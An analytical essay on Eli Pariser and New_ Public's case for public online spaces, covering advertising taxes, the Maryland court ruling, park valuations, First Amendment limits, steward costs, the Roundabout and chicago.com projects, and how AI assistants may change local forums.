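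Allen and Pariser make two arguments for a tax on advertising, and neither quite justifies it. The first is that platforms should pay for harm, as a factory should pay for polluting a river. But the experiments on feeds found small and mixed effects on political hostility, so it would be hard to say how much a platform owes. The second concerns lost newspapers, but a business that wins customers from a rival doesn't normally owe the rival anything. Journalism is unusual because people who never read the paper also benefit when a reporter catches a crooked official, which makes it one of Zuckerman's market failures. That is a good reason for the public to pay for local news, and perhaps for online parks, but it doesn't show that the money must come from a tax on advertising instead of general taxes.

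The practical case is better, because advertising brings in a lot of money. Holliday (2026), in *Civic Media in the Second Gilded Age*, puts Meta's 2025 advertising revenue at $196.1 billion. A 1% tax on that revenue would raise almost $2 billion a year, enough to hire many stewards.

The economists Acemoglu and Johnson, in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, hope the tax will instead push media companies away from advertising and towards subscriptions. The more it did so, the less money it would raise. Public spaces funded by the tax would therefore depend on targeted advertising continuing to thrive, which is a problem if their founders blame targeted advertising for what went wrong.

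In 2021, Maryland became the first American state to tax digital advertising. Companies with at least $100 million in global revenue, and at least $1 million from digital advertising in the state, pay between 2.5% and 10%, according to Forvis Mazars' *Maryland Tax Court Invalidates Landmark Digital Advertising Tax* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Maryland Tax Court Voids Digital Ad Tax* reports that the state expected to raise about $250 million a year for schools.

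On 14 August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court ruled against the state's digital advertising tax in cases brought by Apple, Google and Peacock TV, and ordered refunds for 2022 with interest. PwC's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid in three refund cases* (2026) reports that the court found the tax violated the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law against singling out online commerce, and the constitutional rules on interstate commerce and due process. In one case, the court also held that an exemption for broadcast news media violated the First Amendment. Avalara (2026) reports that the state had collected about $535.5 million up to July and left it unspent during the lawsuits, and expected Maryland to appeal. Illinois, Utah and Washington had passed similar laws within the past year, and TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next*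 (2026) reports that their officials were studying the ruling with some concern.

Much of the trouble comes from states taxing online advertising alone. Austria already taxed print and broadcast advertising at 5% when it introduced a 5% tax on online advertising in 2020. An American state could tax all three too, but it would then be taxing the newspapers that the money was meant to help. Congress has more freedom, because the Internet Tax Freedom Act and the commerce rule restrict the states. But even if the courts uphold a tax, legislators may spend the revenue on something else, as Maryland's did when they chose schools.

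### The $37 trillion park

Pariser cited a calculation that the land under Central Park is worth $37 trillion, or "more than 50 Facebooks", to show that the public already values shared space at far more than an online park would cost. The park covers 843 acres, about 36.7 million square feet, so the calculation implies a price of roughly $1 million per square foot, far more than any land in New York sells for.

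A published appraisal was about 70 times lower. The Real Deal's *Imagine Central Park on the real estate market* (2005) reported that Central Park's estimated value as building land in December 2005 was about $528.8 billion. The Real Deal's *Valuing the big deals* explains how the appraiser, Jonathan Miller, reached his figure, and calls the exercise "fanciful". Miller took off a tenth of the land for roads and pavements, then assumed ten square feet of floor space for every remaining square foot. His total implies $1,600 per square foot of floor, or $14,400 per square foot of park. General inflation would bring it to about $700 billion by 2020, close to the $750 billion at which Pariser valued Facebook. That comparison holds only if a developer could fill the park with towers without lowering Manhattan's prices.

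Pariser's broader point still holds after the correction, since New York does leave hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of land unbuilt. But the city acquired that land in the 1850s, when it lay beyond most of the built-up area, and has never had to buy it at today's price. It is politically much easier for a city to keep a park it already owns than to pay for a new one.

A better figure for Pariser's case comes from a 2009 study, cited by the Landscape Architecture Foundation, which found that Central Park added $17.7 billion to the value of property within three blocks. The owners of that property gain this value without having paid for the park, and a private park owner who charged for entry would struggle to collect it. This is the usual economic reason for funding parks from taxes. The city can recover some of the gain through property tax, but a good online forum may produce no similar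 increase in tax revenue.

### Who would govern

"Public" can refer to several kinds of ownership. A state-run space belongs to a government, whose employees make and enforce the rules. A publicly funded space gets tax money but has an independent body in charge, as the BBC does. A nonprofit space belongs to a private organisation without shareholders, which may rely on donations, membership fees or grants. Khanna thought local governments, nonprofits and the federal government could all create spaces. Pariser told him that New_ Public was working on nonprofit ones, because no part of social media was separate from the pursuit of profit.

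American law would also make it very hard for a government to run the kind of space Pariser has in mind, one that is both open to all and well moderated. A reader commenting on one of New_ Public's newsletters objected that the First Amendment would make it hard to keep extremists off a public platform, and for a state-run platform the reader is largely right. A city that opens an online forum can limit it to a subject, such as next year's budget, and delete anything else. It can also remove threats and a few other kinds of speech that the Constitution doesn't protect, and enforce neutral rules against spam. But it can't delete a post because of the opinion in it, and the Supreme Court held in 2017, in a case about trademarks, that giving offence counts as expressing a viewpoint. Most insults, racial abuse and false claims about vaccines are lawful, so a city's steward would have to leave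 many of them up.

A nonprofit avoids the problem because the First Amendment restricts only the government. The closest precedent is Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck (2019), which involved a private nonprofit that ran public-access television channels on which any Manhattan resident could broadcast. The nonprofit suspended two producers who had made a film critical of it, and they sued. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the First Amendment did not bind the nonprofit, even though the city had chosen it to run the channels. Public funding doesn't usually make a private body part of the government either, but government control can. In 1995 the Court ruled that Amtrak, the national rail company, was part of the government for this purpose because the government had created it and appointed most of its board. A city could therefore pay for an online park, but it would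 be risky for the mayor to appoint the people in charge.

Florida and Texas tried to impose similar limits on private platforms in 2021, passing laws to stop large social networks from removing political views the networks dislike. Zuckerman recounts that the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts in 2024. The laws apply only to very large companies, so they would not cover a town forum.

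The Manhattan case also shows the drawback of this freedom, because the nonprofit shut out two of its critics, who had no constitutional right to get back in. Members of a nonprofit forum need protections that the courts won't give them, such as published rules, an appeal to someone other than the moderator, and a vote on who runs the forum. Nonprofit status guarantees none of these, and many nonprofit boards choose their own successors. Some communities have gone further. Social.coop, a Mastodon server that Zuckerman mentions, is about the closest that social media comes to Ostrom's irrigation systems, because its community both governs it and pays for it.

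### Politicians and donors

Legal independence didn't save the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. Congress created the corporation in 1967 as a private nonprofit that would pass federal money to public radio and television stations while keeping politicians at a distance. To protect it further, Congress normally approved its budget two years ahead. In July 2025, at President Trump's request, Congress took back more than $1 billion that it had already approved. The corporation closed in January 2026.

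The big networks carried on because they had other income. Holliday puts the corporation's share of funding at 1–2% for National Public Radio and around 15% for PBS, the public television network. Many small local stations depended on the corporation far more heavily. An online park with a single public funder would be at least as exposed, since its members would often be arguing about the politicians who set its budget. Holliday points to state funding as an alternative, including a $20 million fund for local news in California and a consortium that finances civic information in New Jersey. These sums are small, but a president can't cancel them, and politicians would have to win in every state to cut them all off.

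Donors can also withdraw, and they can do so without a vote. New_ Public has "millions in philanthropic backing", according to Nieman Lab. The Omidyar Network, funded from Pierre Omidyar's eBay fortune, paid for the 20-country survey behind the signals, so Pariser's tech mogul did provide money to some extent. Donors can shape a field without interfering in any study, by deciding which projects start and which get a second grant. A nonprofit's managers can also change course on their own. Zuckerman describes the National Trust for Local News, which foundations financed to keep local papers in public-spirited hands. After its founding team left, it sold several of its Colorado papers to a for-profit company.

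Carnegie's libraries suggest that conditions on funding aren't always bad. He generally paid for a building only if the town provided the site and promised to spend a tenth of the building's cost every year on running it. His money built the library, but the town paid the librarians and would miss them if it stopped. The same arrangement could work for an online park, with a foundation paying for shared software and a town paying its steward through an independent nonprofit. The town would have to accept that funding the park gave it no say over which posts were removed.

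## The networks built on the idea, and what AI changes

Front Porch Forum, the Vermont network that serves as New_ Public's working model for a local online space, is a company that runs without a town budget or a foundation grant. Its members rated it above Facebook on all fourteen signals. Liebeskind's *Exploring a new social product for local communities* lists it as a public benefit corporation, a business whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as to profit. It started in Burlington in 2006 and spread slowly through the state. Members post under their real names, paid staff read each message before it goes out, and everyone in a town gets the latest messages together in an email. Replies wait for the next issue, which gives angry neighbours time to cool down. Most of the money comes from local business advertising, and some members contribute too.

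Front Porch Forum is a private company that sells advertising, and it runs one of the best civic spaces online. That counts against Pariser's suggestion that private owners in general spend too little on caring for their spaces. It fits his narrower complaint about venture capital, because Front Porch Forum never tried to grow faster than its staff could read members' posts.

### From broadcasters to neighbourhoods

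New_ Public's own work began closer to the state, with its Public Spaces Incubator, which designs and tests tools for online discussion with public service broadcasters. By July 2024 the incubator had partners in Canada, Belgium, Germany and Switzerland, according to Nieman Lab's *Could social media support healthy online conversations?* (2024). These broadcasters have public mandates and large audiences, so the incubator is the closest New_ Public has come to publicly owned online parks. But people go to a broadcaster's website for programmes and news, and New_ Public also wanted to reach people who live in the same town.

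Pariser's co-director, Deepti Doshi, worked with local groups during her seven years at Facebook, where she led a team that supported the volunteers who run its groups. Some told her team that they spent 20 to 60 hours a week on the work and needed better tools. Doshi told Nieman Lab that Facebook kept choosing projects more likely to increase growth or engagement over these requests. Her account is direct evidence for Pariser's premise that platforms neglect care, though she now runs an alternative.

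The Pew Research Center found that 52% of American adults often or sometimes got local news from online groups or forums in 2024, up from 38% in 2018. New_ Public and the Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas then surveyed Americans nationally about these groups and presented the results on 20 November 2025. People valued their local groups but wanted to use them for things such as finding recommendations much more than they actually did, which Stroud called an interest gap. According to New_ Public's *The Local Connection Crisis* (2025), people left when a group turned toxic or made them feel unwelcome, annoyed or overwhelmed. People in cities, suburbs and more rural areas gave similar answers.

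People also tell researchers that they want to exercise more and then don't, so a gap between what people want and what they do is weaker evidence of demand than it looks. The survey's support for stewards is also tentative. Pariser spoke of "some signs that stewardship helps", but a friendly group may find it easier to keep a good steward.

### How Roundabout works

Roundabout is New_ Public's app for towns and neighbourhoods. New_ Public first tried to help stewards on the platforms they already used, but Liebeskind says it gradually concluded that small changes would not be enough. Stewards told the team that email lists and chat apps become overwhelming above about 50 people, and that a post in a Facebook group could drop out of sight within an hour. New_ Public's *Roundabout* says the app is intended for communities of about 10,000 to 50,000 people.

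Roundabout has channels for subjects such as parenting, schools and new businesses instead of one feed. Events go into a calendar, and advice that stays useful goes into a section of guides. A local steward starts each community, invites people and sets its rules with them. Pariser said at the survey event that stewards on Facebook are always fighting the algorithm to highlight what they want. Roundabout is meant to let the steward choose what to highlight.

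The first five pilots were in Burlington, North Carolina; Richmond, Virginia; North Chattanooga, Tennessee; rural Lincoln County, Wisconsin; and Conestoga Valley, Pennsylvania. Lincoln County's steward, Kyle, is a librarian and a parks commissioner, and Conestoga Valley's is a lieutenant in a volunteer fire company. According to New_ Public's *Introducing Roundabout*, hundreds of people responded to the call for pilot locations, and the team looked for applicants with a record of bringing neighbours together. The applicants it chose then met with the team three times a week for three months.

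In six months, the five pilots gained more than 5,000 accounts and listed more than 2,000 local events, according to Woodcock Foundation's *New_Public*, a page by one of the project's funders. Each pilot averaged about 1,000 accounts in total and 15 events a week. If the five places are the intended size, between 2% and 10% of their residents signed up. *Building an ecosystem for mission-driven founders* (Doshi, Brundrett and Kramer, 2026) reports that by 22 November 2026 Roundabout was running in 11 communities with more than 25,000 "neighbors". Trei Brundrett, who leads the project, says it has to grow "steward by steward", and that chasing growth at all costs would have made this impossible.

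These numbers show that a good steward can get people to sign up. They don't show how many came back, how many wrote anything, or whether the people who joined were already regulars at town meetings. They also don't measure social trust, which New_ Public says is Roundabout's goal. Hundreds of places applied, so the team could quite cheaply survey residents of similar towns with and without Roundabout, before the launch and a year after. Without such a comparison, it will be hard to separate the app's effect from that of the unusual people who run it.

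### A network for Chicago

Chicago.com is a much bigger test. Chicago Public Media, the nonprofit that owns the radio station WBEZ and the Chicago Sun-Times, launched it with New_ Public in October 2026. The Chicago Community Trust, a local foundation, had given Chicago Public Media the unused web address. In a survey of more than 1,000 residents, 37% had trouble finding information about their own neighbourhood, compared with 27% for national news (Rodriguez, 2026, *Chicago Public Media readies chicago.com, a citywide community hub*). Chicago Public Media names Front Porch Forum among its models.

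The site runs on Roundabout's software. It has a forum for neighbours, an events calendar, guides that residents write, and a feed of stories from several local newsrooms. Each community is to have a paid steward with roots in the area. More than 4,000 people joined waitlists for the first five communities, according to The Lenfest Institute's *Context Window* (2026). A waitlist signup is even weaker evidence than an account, because it takes a minute and involves no commitment.

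Paying stewards would make a citywide network expensive. Chicago, with about 2.7 million people, would need 54 communities of 50,000 people or 270 communities of 10,000. The table is based on one full-time steward per community, at an illustrative cost of $60,000 a year each, including taxes and benefits. The last two columns apply that figure to a country of 340 million people.

| Residents per community | Stewards in Chicago | Yearly cost | Stewards in the United States | Yearly cost |
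|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 54 | $3.2 million | 6,800 | $408 million |
| 30,000 | 90 | $5.4 million | about 11,300 | $680 million |
| 10,000 | 270 | $16.2 million | 34,000 | $2.0 billion |

For Chicago this comes to between $1.20 and $6 per resident a year. That is cheap for a public service but a lot for a charity like New_ Public, which was aiming for a total budget of $5 million to $6 million in 2024. Nationally, even the most expensive version would cost about as much as a 1% tax on Meta's advertising revenue would raise. But one steward may not be enough for 50,000 people, because some Facebook volunteers were already working 60 hours a week on their groups.

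Liebeskind compares a small group chat to a Little Free Library, the box of books that someone puts up in a front yard, and a forum for a whole town to a public library. Volunteers can look after a group chat, but a town forum needs trained staff, and he would like these stewards to be as well known in their towns as librarians and teachers. Towns pay librarians out of taxes, but no American town has yet agreed to pay stewards on Roundabout that way.

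### How much of the 2020 proposal survives

Pariser told The Verge in 2019 that he wanted some platforms to be publicly owned, but Roundabout and chicago.com belong to nonprofits. New_ Public has considered turning Roundabout into a cooperative or a public benefit corporation, and hopes to fund it from donations, grants and perhaps advertising. Until it decides on a structure, residents have stewards who listen to them but no guaranteed power to overrule the owner.

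Roundabout's users may be able to leave more easily than Facebook's can. *Chicago's social network is a huge bet for news*, an enthusiastic blog essay of August 2026, reports that Roundabout uses AT Protocol, the shared technical standard behind Bluesky. The network is closed for now because the standard doesn't yet properly support private spaces. Once it does, other developers should be able to build apps and communities that connect to Chicago's. Wikipedia's editors have a similar freedom to copy the encyclopedia and start again, but people who leave Roundabout also need their neighbours to come with them.

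The move to small local spaces also changes which strangers people meet. In 2020 Pariser praised the park for bringing together people who would otherwise avoid one another. Black and white Chicagoans largely live in different parts of the city, so a forum for each neighbourhood could reproduce that separation. His own example of a school closure in Oakland needs a citywide space. Chicago Public Media has promised one. According to Chi Hack Night's *Online* (2026), a notice for a talk on the project, residents will be able to connect around shared interests as well as neighbourhood issues. A citywide channel for parents or cyclists might do more for Pariser's original aim than any neighbourhood forum.

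Politics is different, because people in the same small town often vote differently. Pariser told Nieman Lab about towns where the only online group had split into what were effectively a Biden group and a Trump group. Keeping such a group together would provide the friction he wanted, and a steward could do it without attracting anyone from outside. Many groups stay together by banning national politics, which keeps opponents in contact but stops them from discussing the subject on which they most need to reach an understanding.

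### After the feed

By 2026 Pariser thought the feed was disappearing. In May, New_ Public presented *After the Feed*, research on how AI will change the way people get information and meet one another. It calls this new period the agentic interface era. An agentic interface is an AI assistant that gathers and summarises information for one user, in place of a feed or website that many people share. *AI may be the new gatekeepers, but human connection is more needed*, a blog essay sympathetic to New_ Public, quotes the group's examples: a chat with Claude, or a briefing from a personal agent, "an interface built for an audience of one".

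This revives the worry of *The Filter Bubble* in a stronger form, because an assistant can draw on more than people's clicks. Public Media Innovators, a newsletter for American public broadcasters, notes in its account of the presentation that an assistant may also have access to their email, calendar and documents. Its columnist adds that people in the old filter bubble still had to look for something, whereas a morning briefing arrives by itself. Angelica Quicksey, New_ Public's managing director, calls the danger a "filter bubble of one". Johnson, who interviewed her, writes in *We Don't Have to Build the Filter Bubble of One* that this will happen by default unless someone designs against it.

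New_ Public also argues that AI is ruining the open platforms by making posts, fake accounts and harassment easy to produce, so likes and follower counts no longer show that real people care about something. Users retreat to group chats and other small spaces where they know who is talking. tchop, a company that sells community apps, repeats the presentation's claim that bots generated 51% of internet traffic in 2024. That traffic includes visits from the software search engines use to scan websites, so the figure doesn't mean that bots wrote half of what people read on Facebook.

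If attention is easy to fake, trust becomes scarce. New_ Public uses the term "thick reputation" for trust earned over time, such as through two years of thoughtful contributions to a community, or through the word of people one already trusts. A neighbourhood forum with a steward can track this reputation, and a bot would struggle to imitate it. The presentation also argues that humans have an advantage in connection, belonging and creative expression, and adds that most people don't want to "hang out with your best friend's agent". That is probably true of friends, but millions of people already talk to chatbots for company, so humans may face some competition in providing belonging.

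The most hopeful claim is Johnson's, that a platform for a community of 500 people once cost millions to build and can now run for a few hundred dollars a month. The first figure is exaggerated, since hobbyists have run forums of that size on free software for more than twenty years. AI has made it cheap to build software designed for one particular community. This helps online parks, but it doesn't reduce the larger expense of paying stewards. At $300 a month, the software costs $3,600 a year, a small fraction of one steward's pay. Cheaper software therefore strengthens Pariser's premise that care is the expensive part.

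Pariser also discussed the research on Semafor's podcast Mixed Signals. In *Eli Pariser on the end of the feed* (2026), the hosts ask whether centralising everyone's attention was a mistake. Pariser had already implied as much in his second Wired essay, where he called for many connected spaces instead of one giant network.

### If people ask the assistant instead

New_ Public expects the decline of the feed to leave room for better spaces, but people who stop scrolling may not go anywhere else. NETA, an association of public television stations, advertised a talk by Quicksey with the question "will people still come to us, or chat with AI instead?"

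Pariser's best argument also points to a difficulty for online parks. He argues that people go to the library for the books and find community there as a by-product. People visit a local forum for tag sales, lost pets, plumbers and Saturday's events. An AI assistant can already handle some of these errands without showing anyone a neighbour's opinion of the new bike lane. If people no longer need the forum for errands, it will have to attract them with a sense of belonging alone, and few people open an app for that reason.

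Stack Overflow is a site where programmers answer one another's questions. The number of new questions fell steeply after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Programmers could get a quick answer without waiting for a stranger or risking a rude reply, and the site lost the exchanges that others used to learn from.

Local forums are better protected from AI than Stack Overflow was. Stack Overflow's old answers were public, and AI companies could train their models on them. A model can't supply recent local information, such as which plumber turned up in Burlington last Tuesday, unless somebody there writes it down. If everyone asks an assistant and nobody posts, the assistant will have nothing to summarise. A forum could block outside assistants from reading its posts, which would give people a reason to visit, or it could admit them and hope they send people to its events. Admitting them suits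 a network that wants to use open standards, but it also makes it easier for people to take the information without interacting with their neighbours.

So far the evidence of a general retreat is mixed. In a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, reported by Public Media Innovators, about half used chatbots and 24% used them daily, but only 13% used them to get news. That is far fewer than the half who got local news from online groups two years earlier, although the two surveys asked different questions and people are taking up AI quickly. SmarterArticles' *The Comfortable Exit* (2026) links AI summaries to a rise in passive news users, who follow the news once a week at most and have little interest in it. The Reuters Institute found that 25% of respondents across 48 markets were in this group in 2026, up from 16% in 2021. AI can't explain the whole rise, because it is measured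 from before ChatGPT's release, and people who had already lost interest may simply find summaries convenient.

### AI inside the forums

New_ Public and its partners use AI themselves. On chicago.com, software labels stories from local newsrooms by topic and place. Matt Watson, who runs product development at Chicago Public Media, told a conference that residents should be able to ask for news about one topic in one neighbourhood. This is useful to someone who wants news about nearby schools, but it is also personalisation, which Pariser wrote a book warning against. It could let a resident of the North Side go for months without reading about the South Side. However, readers choose this filter themselves and can see what it is, unlike the filters Pariser criticised.

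Roundabout also uses AI in moderation, an approach its team borrowed from the Public Spaces Incubator. In 2024 Doshi described how such a tool might separate clearly acceptable comments from clearly unacceptable ones and pass the doubtful ones to a person. It could also take over dull jobs, such as checking that a new member lives in the town. Stewards are the main expense, so a tool that let each of them look after more people would change the figures for Chicago considerably.

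Quicksey has doubts about this saving. She told Johnson about research on call centres, where self-service systems took the easy calls and left staff with only the hard ones. The staff burned out faster, because the easy calls had given them a rest. A steward who no longer welcomes newcomers or approves bake sale notices might spend the whole day on quarrels, and would know fewer of the people involved. Johnson says burnout is already the most common reason that online communities collapse. If the research applies to stewards too, New_ Public should be careful about assuming that paid hours will fall by as much as the time AI saves.

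An AI assistant could also work for a group. Kwong (2026) complains in *Newsroom AI agents should help people talk about the news* that publishers design news for individuals, though people have always made sense of it together, at dinner or in the office. He predicts that in 2027 newsrooms will put AI agents into their discussion forums to supply background, recall what members said before and help moderate. This would avoid the filter bubble of one, since everybody in the forum would see the same answer. But if the agent answers a newcomer's request for a good dentist within two seconds, the newcomer loses the chance to hear from six neighbours.
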